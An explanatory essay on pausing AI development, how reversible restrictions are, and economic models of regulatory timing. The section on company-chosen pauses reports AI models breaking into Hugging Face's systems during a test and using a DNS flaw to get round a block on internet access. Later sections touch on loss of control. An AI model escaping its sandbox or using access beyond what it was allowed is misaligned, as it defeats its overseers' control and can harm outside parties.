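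For European farmers, the halt on GM crops has never really ended. The only GM crop they grow commercially in the EU is a maize approved in 1998. The German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012. In 2015 the EU let governments ban GM crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did. Opponents were well organised, supermarkets had taken GM food off their shelves, and shoppers saw no benefit to themselves in crops that mainly helped farmers. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a trade case against the halt in 2006, but they cared about selling their harvests to Europe, and nobody with similar influence cared whether European farmers could plant GM crops.

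AI has far more satisfied users than GM maize ever had, which should make a long halt less likely. But most American voters in 2026 opposed a data centre in their own community. Restrictions on data centres could last for the same reason as those on GM crops, which is that the opponents live nearby and the benefits go mostly to other people.

Germany's nuclear exit shows how a decision that is easy to reverse at first can become almost impossible to reverse later. Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out its reactors. In late 2010 a new government extended their lives by an average of 12 years, which took only a vote because the reactors were still running and fully staffed. The Fukushima accident in Japan happened three months later, and by the summer of 2011 parliament had restored the exit, with 2022 as the last year. The final three reactors closed in April 2023, slightly late because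 of the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called the exit a mistake, but the companies that ran the reactors are dismantling them and have said they don't want to restart them.

Sweden's parliament decided after a 1980 referendum to give up nuclear power by 2010. In 2010 it allowed new reactors again, but nobody has finished one since. Suppliers and skilled builders across Western Europe had moved to other work. Finland began building its Olkiluoto 3 reactor in 2005, after the region had built hardly any reactors for a long time, and took nearly 18 years to bring it into regular service.

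| Restriction | Began | First reversal | Time | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months | One person could revoke it |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | August 2024 | May 2026 | 21 months | Standards were late and the duties hadn't started |
| Colorado's AI law | May 2024 | August 2025 | 15 months | Organised business opposition, and the duties hadn't started |
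| Recombinant DNA pause | July 1974 | February 1975 | 7 months | The researchers who called it planned how to end it |
| EU halt on GM crops | Late 1998 | May 2004, for imports | 5½ years | Organised opposition and little benefit to shoppers |
| German nuclear exit | 2002 | 2010, undone in 2011 | 8 years | Reactors and staff were still in place |

The three older cases are a small sample, and a different choice of technologies could make restrictions look more or less lasting. Still, the nuclear case shows that a pause can get harder to end even if nobody defends it, because the people and equipment needed to resume work disappear. AI is less exposed to this than nuclear power, because the papers, the code and the trained models would survive a halt.

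Investors might not return so readily after a pause. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI has progressed quickly mainly because companies keep investing more, that markets are easily frightened, and that lost momentum would be hard to regain, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter". The post offers little evidence on how long such a winter would last, and the internet kept growing after the fibre-optic bust. Still, a halt long enough for chip designers and factories to turn to other work would be harder to reverse than one lasting a few months.

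### Pauses that companies choose

Companies have recently slowed their own work several times, and those pauses have been easy to end. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it did this because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July, and because early evidence suggested that its coming model Astra might cross the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

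Another suspension of training lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. It came after experimental models used a flaw in the internet's address system to get round a block on outside access, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The restart became public about three weeks later, when Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tightened security and cut off internet access. In such cases, the company that pauses training also decides when the problem is solved.

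No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay is at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company wants time to better protect its model weights and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. They may have risen for other reasons, and six weeks is a very short pause, but investors evidently aren't alarmed by every delay.

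Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Amodei has committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which would let them answer the question.

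In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal limit on the speed of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day version on its own. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match. He rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

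### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project put these measures into its model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly low.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
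|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pause delays progress by only a few days because only one kind of work stops. Anthropic's researchers keep working with their current models, and the run that starts in January can include whatever they discover in the meantime. The main loss is that they get the next model later. If that model made research 6% faster than the current one does (an invented figure), getting it 42 days late would lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress.

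A waiting period gains more time because it applies to each new model, but research continues during the wait. Using the same model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They point out that researchers would still have the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

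All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, which is very uncertain and hadn't anticipated this year's speed-up. They also don't measure the benefit of having more time to protect model weights. If that is part of the delay's purpose, a six-week delay provides six more weeks of security work before the next model exists, however little it slows capabilities. That would still be only a start if Christiano is right about how long proper security takes.

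The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about much more than arithmetic. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, government testing and evaluators inside companies, and thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models. But the group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so this would probably need an international agreement. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race ahead, development would resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. The pause therefore has a clear condition for ending, but a rival government could end it by refusing to agree.

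Others object that Amodei's own steps are too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six generations of models before people lose control and no progress during each wait. Even then, waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days. He thinks a company that risks destroying the world should slow down regardless of what its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes Amodei's opposition to weakening state laws and legal liability but calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

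### Easy to lift and easy to abandon

An expiry date, or sunset clause, is the simplest way to make a restriction reversible, because the people who want to keep the rule then have to win a vote. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. The ban lapsed in September 2004 because the gun lobby opposed renewal and Congress never held a decisive vote, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. Congress has repeatedly renewed another temporary law, the 1988 ban on guns that metal detectors can't find, which has no comparable opposition. AI companies have money and a reason to oppose renewing rules they dislike, so a temporary rule of that kind would probably lapse, as the rifle ban did.

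Suppose, with invented numbers, that a divided Congress has a 30% chance of passing an AI bill in any year, and that any bill it passes is the right one. A pointless rule with no end date then has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of surviving for two years. If a sunset clause ends a rule after two years, a rule that is still needed has the same 49% chance of lapsing. If losing a needed rule is ten times as bad as keeping a pointless one, the sunset clause is worth including only if the chance that the rule will still be needed is below about 9%. Sunset clauses are therefore sensible for paperwork rules but risky for rules that guard against a permanent catastrophe.

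Another approach keeps a restriction in place until a condition is met. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree on limits they won't cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One limit would be based on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that companies could game it. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would presumably score badly on ordinary text and so stay within the limit.

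Vague conditions are even easier to bend. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises plans that let a company proceed once it has convinced auditors that its model is safe. Nobody yet knows what a convincing argument would look like for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would be making contested judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on as before, now with the auditors' approval. He adds that developers shouldn't wait until danger is imminent to slow down, since slowing down may prove harder than expected.

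Anthropic's record supports the worry that competitive pressure can weaken commitments to pause. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it made that promise conditional, arguing that stopping alone made little sense while competitors went ahead. Nine months later it delayed a training run that the revised policy didn't require it to delay, so the weaker promise hasn't made it careless, but it can still drop any voluntary commitment it no longer wants to keep.

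A vague condition can also keep a restriction in place after its reason has ended. The governments that blocked GM crops got the labelling rules they had demanded, but several kept voting against approvals.

A fixed waiting period avoids most of this, because anyone can check whether it has ended. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a detailed version. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use the model only for safety testing until the period ended. The period would initially be ten days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then have to confirm or revoke the decision. Training could continue throughout, which would avoid an overhang. The drawback is that the period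 ends regardless of the test results, so somebody still needs the power to stop a model that fails.

By the AI Futures Project's estimate, a 60-day wait that proved pointless would delay the benefits of AI by a few months, even if nobody ever repealed it. That would be a real loss to people who are ill now, but a limited one, so lawmakers can reasonably leave a short waiting period in place without an expiry date. A ban on training could delay those benefits for as long as it lasted, so there is a stronger case for setting a date on which legislators must review it. If they fear that opponents would let the ban lapse, they can require a public vote on that date and keep the ban in force until they have held one.

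## What economic models say about when to act

Economists have tried to calculate when the risk of a needless restriction outweighs the risk of acting too late. They started with pollution, where a government may regret either the damage it allowed or the money it made people spend on prevention.

### Lasting damage and wasted money

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two conflicting effects. If people expect to learn more about a pollutant that stays in the environment, they have a reason to emit less of it now, in case the damage turns out to be permanent. They also have a reason to buy less pollution-control equipment now, because they can't get the money back if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. Arrow and Fisher's argument about the redwoods involves only the first effect, since leaving a forest alone requires no equipment.

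Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through an example in which the two effects nearly cancel. A policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears naturally each year. At an interest rate of 4%, ending the emissions is worth $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours acting now. But in ten years people will learn whether the annual damage is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely, and the policy is worth its cost only if it is $30.

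- Waiting ten years saves 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.67) = $1.33 billion, because there is an even chance of never having to pay, and a dollar paid in ten years costs only 67 cents today.
- Waiting also causes extra damage worth $1.24 billion.

So waiting is better by about $90 million. If only 1% of the pollution disappeared each year, the extra damage would be worth $1.49 billion, and acting now would be better by about $160 million.

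Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this example. If the damage might turn out to be zero or $40, waiting is better by about $500 million, even though the worst case is worse. If the damage proves high, the government will adopt the policy in ten years anyway, so exactly how high doesn't affect the comparison. The advantage of waiting depends on how much the government would regret having spent $2 billion if the damage proved low. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

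*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) applies the same reasoning to a case where news arrives continually. With similar numbers and no uncertainty, a government should act once the damage reaches $16 a ton. With moderate uncertainty about future damage, it should wait until the damage reaches $32, because adopting the policy commits people to its whole future cost, while another month's delay adds only one more month of emissions.

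Both results depend on the policy being hard to undo, and Pindyck admits that treating its whole cost as unrecoverable may be extreme. In the ten-year example, acting now is again the better choice if the government can abandon the policy after ten years and recover more than about three-quarters of the cost.

*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) added uncertainty and learning to an existing model of warming and found that, for most of the values it tried, governments that expected to learn more about climate change should cut emissions less now. Many economists had assumed that such governments should cut more. The paper showed that this doesn't follow, because even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet the conditions under which earlier theory could settle the question. A likely reason for cutting less is that future governments can respond to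 bad news by cutting harder. The prospect of better information is a reason to cut more now mainly if those governments would want to remove gases already in the air.

Early restriction therefore works best when the damage lasts and the restriction is easy to lift, and delay works best when the damage fades and the restriction uses up money or skills that can't be recovered. A 60-day waiting period for new AI models is easy to end, but closing an industry until its engineers retire, as Germany did with nuclear power, is hard to reverse.

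The argument for delay also holds only if the government can still act after the bad news comes. If a harm can happen suddenly and leave nobody able to respond, waiting another month risks much more than a month's extra damage, and the good news principle no longer applies.

### Learning by waiting or by using

Most models of AI timing ask how quickly people should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Waiting in these models means delaying the technology, whereas in Pindyck's examples it means delaying the rule.

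*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses, which would come to light at an unpredictable date. Each sector that had already switched would then have some chance of being unable to go back. For example, schools that adopt chatbots might be unable to give them up even after finding that students learn less. People learn by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

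A sector should switch when

$$\text{extra output this year} > \mu \times \lambda \times \eta \times \text{loss from being stuck}$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance that the technology is harmful, given what people know so far. $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which the harm would come to light if it exists, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector can't go back.

In the worked example, $\mu$ starts at 20%, $\lambda$ is 5% a year and $\eta$ is one half. After 20 years without a disaster, $\mu$ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. If it improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, every sector has switched after about 40 years. If it improves 1.8 points faster, the full switch takes almost 60 years.

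In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should, surprisingly, spread more slowly. They assume that harm grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement means more damage in sectors that cannot stop using it. Most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little.

Those decades depend heavily on the example's other assumptions. The two technologies start out equally good, so people give up little by waiting at first. Under the rule above, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. An AI system that was already much better than what it replaced would justify switching sooner, at least in the safer sectors. The calculation also works only if output grows more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4% a year in the example, so it can't handle the explosive growth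 that some forecasters expect.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) assumes that people can discover that a technology is harmful only by using it, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology lasts two years and that a year of full use is worth 1 if the technology is harmless and −3 if it is harmful. Without learning, people should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%.

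| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first-year use without learning | With learning from use, if people can stop | With learning from use, if they can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone | Everyone | Two-thirds |
| 26% | Nobody | Everyone | Just under half |
| 35% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |

If the chance of harm is 26%, full use in the first year loses 0.04 on average (0.74 × 1 − 0.26 × 3). But it shows for certain whether the technology is harmful, so people keep it for a second year only if it is harmless. The second year is worth 0.74 on average, which brings the whole plan to 0.70. If people can't stop, the same plan is worth −0.08, so they should try the technology on a smaller scale.

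The advice therefore depends heavily on whether people can stop. If they can, learning from use is always a reason to adopt at least as fast as they otherwise would. If they can't, the chance to learn is a reason for optimists to adopt more slowly, to avoid committing everyone, and for some pessimists to adopt a little to find out more.

Gans's objection also applies to the earlier example of a technology that earns 10 at once and then has a 20% chance of costing 100. Holding back was worth 24 with news and 4 without. If $\ell$ is the chance that news arrives even when the technology is not used, holding back is worth $4 + 20\ell$. Going ahead irreversibly is worth 14, so it is the better choice when $\ell$ is below 50%.

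Gans points out that laboratory tests work best when a product behaves in use much as it did in the test, as building materials do, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. AI poses both kinds of risk. Britain's AI Security Institute can test whether an unreleased model can break into a simulated network, but no laboratory can test how ten years of chatbot use would affect recruitment into a profession. A government could therefore reasonably hold back models with dangerous abilities until it has tested them, while letting people use ordinary models in ways that they can stop.

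In Gans's model, if people can stop using a technology, spending on protection against its harms makes learning from its use less valuable. Protection reduces the damage a mistake would do, so there is less to gain from discovering the mistake early.

### Rules for a regulator who knows less than the developer

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer who is less worried about an AI system's dangers than the rest of society. They assume that the developer can still withdraw the system after a limited release. Under the best policy in their model, the regulator either allows full release or requires a test on a limited group of users. If it requires a test, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it.

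Economists usually prefer to make companies pay for the harm they cause. That works for AI only if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Suppose a system would earn its developer 50, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that it causes 1,000 in damage. By the regulator's estimate, the expected damage is 100, so the developer shouldn't release it. A developer who puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only 10 in compensation and releases it anyway. The regulator could charge a tax in advance, but it would have to adjust the tax to what each developer believes, and developers would gain by pretending to be more worried than they are. If the regulator requires a test instead, it doesn't need to know what developers believe.

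Guerreiro and colleagues mention that people used to doubt a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. In April 2026 Anthropic did something similar when it gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model.

The two-stage policy is useful only if a release can be withdrawn. Otherwise, testing a model by releasing it comes too late to help, so a developer who plans to publish a model's weights would have to test it through a staged release.

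The model also assumes that the regulator can learn enough from a small group, but some harms take years to appear or affect people who never use the product. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by leaving some uncertainty after the test. If enough remains, a developer may withdraw a system that seems fairly harmless.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) drops the assumption that people can withdraw a technology, so in its model a technology's scale can stay the same or rise but never fall. People learn about the technology's dangers as it grows and as time passes. Compared with the regulator, the developer cares less about harm to others or gains more from success, and may also know more.

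They propose an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the developer may scale up in each period. The regulator moves the cap as evidence arrives. At each date, the cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology, using only the information it has. Below the cap, the developer can do as it likes and pays no tax.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better guaranteed result than the adaptive speed limit when the regulator doesn't know how the developer learns or exactly what it wants. They also prove that, when the technology can take only a limited number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

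The first theorem holds because the worst case for the regulator is a developer that knows nothing extra and goes as fast as the cap allows, which gives society exactly what the regulator would have chosen. A developer that goes slower than the cap must have a reason, such as private evidence of danger. Since the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, society also gains from any delay the developer prefers.

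The result still holds if waiting also gives engineers time to make the technology safer. But it gives little guidance on where to set the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic debate, along with who should decide and how to enforce the limit. They also think the pause many public figures called for in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models haven't caused significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

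| Model | Can people undo adoption? | How they learn | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Only sometimes | By waiting | Start slowly, with the safest sectors first |
| Gans | Both cases | By using | Adopt fast if people can stop, more carefully if they can't |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Yes | By testing on some users | Test, then release or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | No | By using and by waiting | Cap each increase in scale and adjust the cap |

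Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models is a crude version of a speed limit. It doesn't adjust automatically to evidence or cap how much more capable each new model can be.

### When nobody can learn from the mistake

In all four models, people are still alive when they discover that a technology is harmful, and they can respond, even if only by refusing to scale it up further. That might not be possible if humans lose control of AI. In the table of first-year use, full adoption at a 26% chance of harm was worth 0.70. Suppose that 5% of harmful technologies also do permanent damage of 100 before anyone can stop them. That adds an expected loss of 0.26 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.3, so people should no longer adopt the technology at all.

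In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can limit both the risk of a permanent loss of control and the delay to AI development. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The AI Futures Project thinks this period would last 18 months at full speed. The regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. Twelve months is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

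Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's example, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. The AI Futures Project's judgements imply that each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company uses all its chips for safety research, so reaching the ceiling would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so safety research must be at least 57% as productive as those judgements imply.

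In the most cautious schedule that Gan studies in detail, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then carries out the same development it would have done at full speed. Its computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts development a year late, it needs only an eighth of its chips for research that would have taken half of them a year earlier. It can use the spare chips for more safety research.

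If safety research is only just productive enough for this schedule to meet both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would lose all the value of AI services in the first two years, which is 13% of the value over five years. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, the company could instead learn for seven and a half months, and customers would lose 4% of the five-year value.

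These figures come from one group's judgements, not from measurements. The schedule also assumes that what researchers learn early will still help make later models safe. If most useful safety research needs the newest models, as Bostrom believes, the long opening period would achieve much less.

The calculation treats the rival only as a fixed deadline. If the rival needed six months to catch up instead of 12, the company would have 24 months in total, and safety research would have to be at least 72% as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. A real rival could respond to a slowdown by racing harder, stealing the leader's models or slowing down too.

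*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) focuses on rivalry, modeling two developers who race to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything, but if the system escapes control, both suffer equally, whoever built it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each developer 1,000, and that a successful launch is worth 100 to the winner. Launching first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, and letting the rival launch is worth −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. Launching is therefore better by 80, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect that difference because the expected loss from it is the same whoever launches. Tan calls the range of cases in which developers launch despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

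This is a good explanation of why a large shared danger may not deter anyone, but it depends on the rival being certain to launch. If a developer that holds back creates some chance that the rival will also hold back for good, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In the example, a developer should hold back if that chance is above 40%, or above 4% if the loss from the catastrophe is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Tan cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint on both sides can last if the danger is larger than the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while the race for AGI is already under way.

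Developers also need to see whether the other side is holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of an AI race, a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a lag, because companies at first keep their newest models to themselves. Outside evaluators with access to internal models would shorten that lag.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make a developer liable for a catastrophe, with damages set at twice each side's loss. A court could never collect after human extinction, but Tan argues that the threat would still discourage unsafe launches, because a developer can't tell beforehand how bad the accident will be. The other is to share the winnings so that neither side gains by being first. In the example, the loser would receive half of the 100.

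Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the prize stays the same. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in are some evidence against this, but they were short.

### When officials don't follow the plan

The regulators in these models act as the evidence warrants, and none of the models includes the lobbying that real regulators face. In Pindyck's example, the government adopts the policy after ten years if the damage proves high, but after ten years of growth the industry might be able to block it. Guerreiro and colleagues' regulator withdraws a system that fails its test, but users might force a real regulator to back down, as GPT-4o's users did with OpenAI.

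Koh and Sanguanmoo come closest to the problem, because they ask whether the regulator would keep to its own policy. But they assume the regulator's aims stay the same. If lobbying changes those aims, the adjustable cap that makes their policy efficient also makes it easy to weaken. A fixed rule is harder for lobbyists to change but can't respond to evidence.

People who want a restriction to continue can also lobby. A simple way to include both kinds of lobbying is to add two probabilities to the example of the technology that earns 10 at once. In that example, waiting for news is worth 24, going ahead with no way back is worth 14, and going ahead with the ability to undo it for 5 is worth 33.

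Let $q$ be the chance that a restriction outlasts its reason, so that people learn that the technology is good but still can't use it. Waiting is then worth

$$24(1 - q)$$

This is worse than going ahead irreversibly once $q$ is above 5/12 (about 42%), as with an opportunity that might disappear during the year.

Let $w$ be the chance that people go ahead expecting to be able to reverse course, get bad news, and then find that they can't. Going ahead is then worth

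$$10 + 24 - 0.2 \times [5(1 - w) + 100w] = 33 - 19w$$

This falls below the 24 from waiting if $w$ is above 9/19, or about 47%. So going ahead may still be the better choice even if the plan to undo the step later is quite unreliable.

Both things can go wrong, so the comparison should include both. Going ahead is better when $19w$ is less than $9 + 24q$. The answer also depends on the size of the harm, which is 100 in the original example. The table shows how likely a failed reversal can be before waiting becomes better.

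| Chance that the restriction outlasts its reason ($q$) | Highest acceptable chance of a failed reversal ($w$), if the harm is 100 | If the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 5.7% |
| 25% | 79% | 7.5% |
| 50% | Any | 10.6% |
| 100% | Any | 16.6% |

If the harm is 100, the chance that a restriction never ends and the chance that a reversal fails matter about equally, and people who worry about permanent restrictions have a strong argument. If a restriction has an even chance of never ending, going ahead is better even if the decision to go ahead certainly can't be reversed. If the harm is 1,000, the chance of a failed reversal matters much more, because a failed reversal brings the full harm, while a needless permanent restriction loses at most the 24 that waiting was worth. Even a restriction that is certain to be permanent is better than going ahead if a reversal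 has more than a one-in-six chance of failing.

Nobody has measured $q$ or $w$ for AI. Governments withdrew or weakened several AI rules within two years, which suggests a low $q$ for rules that haven't yet taken effect. But some technology rules last, and farmers in the EU still can't grow most GM crops.

The chance that a reversal fails varies more from one step to another. It is close to zero for a closed model in its first weeks, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, and close to 100% for published weights. When a hospital or an insurer depends on AI, the chance probably rises every year that it trains fewer people to do the work without AI.
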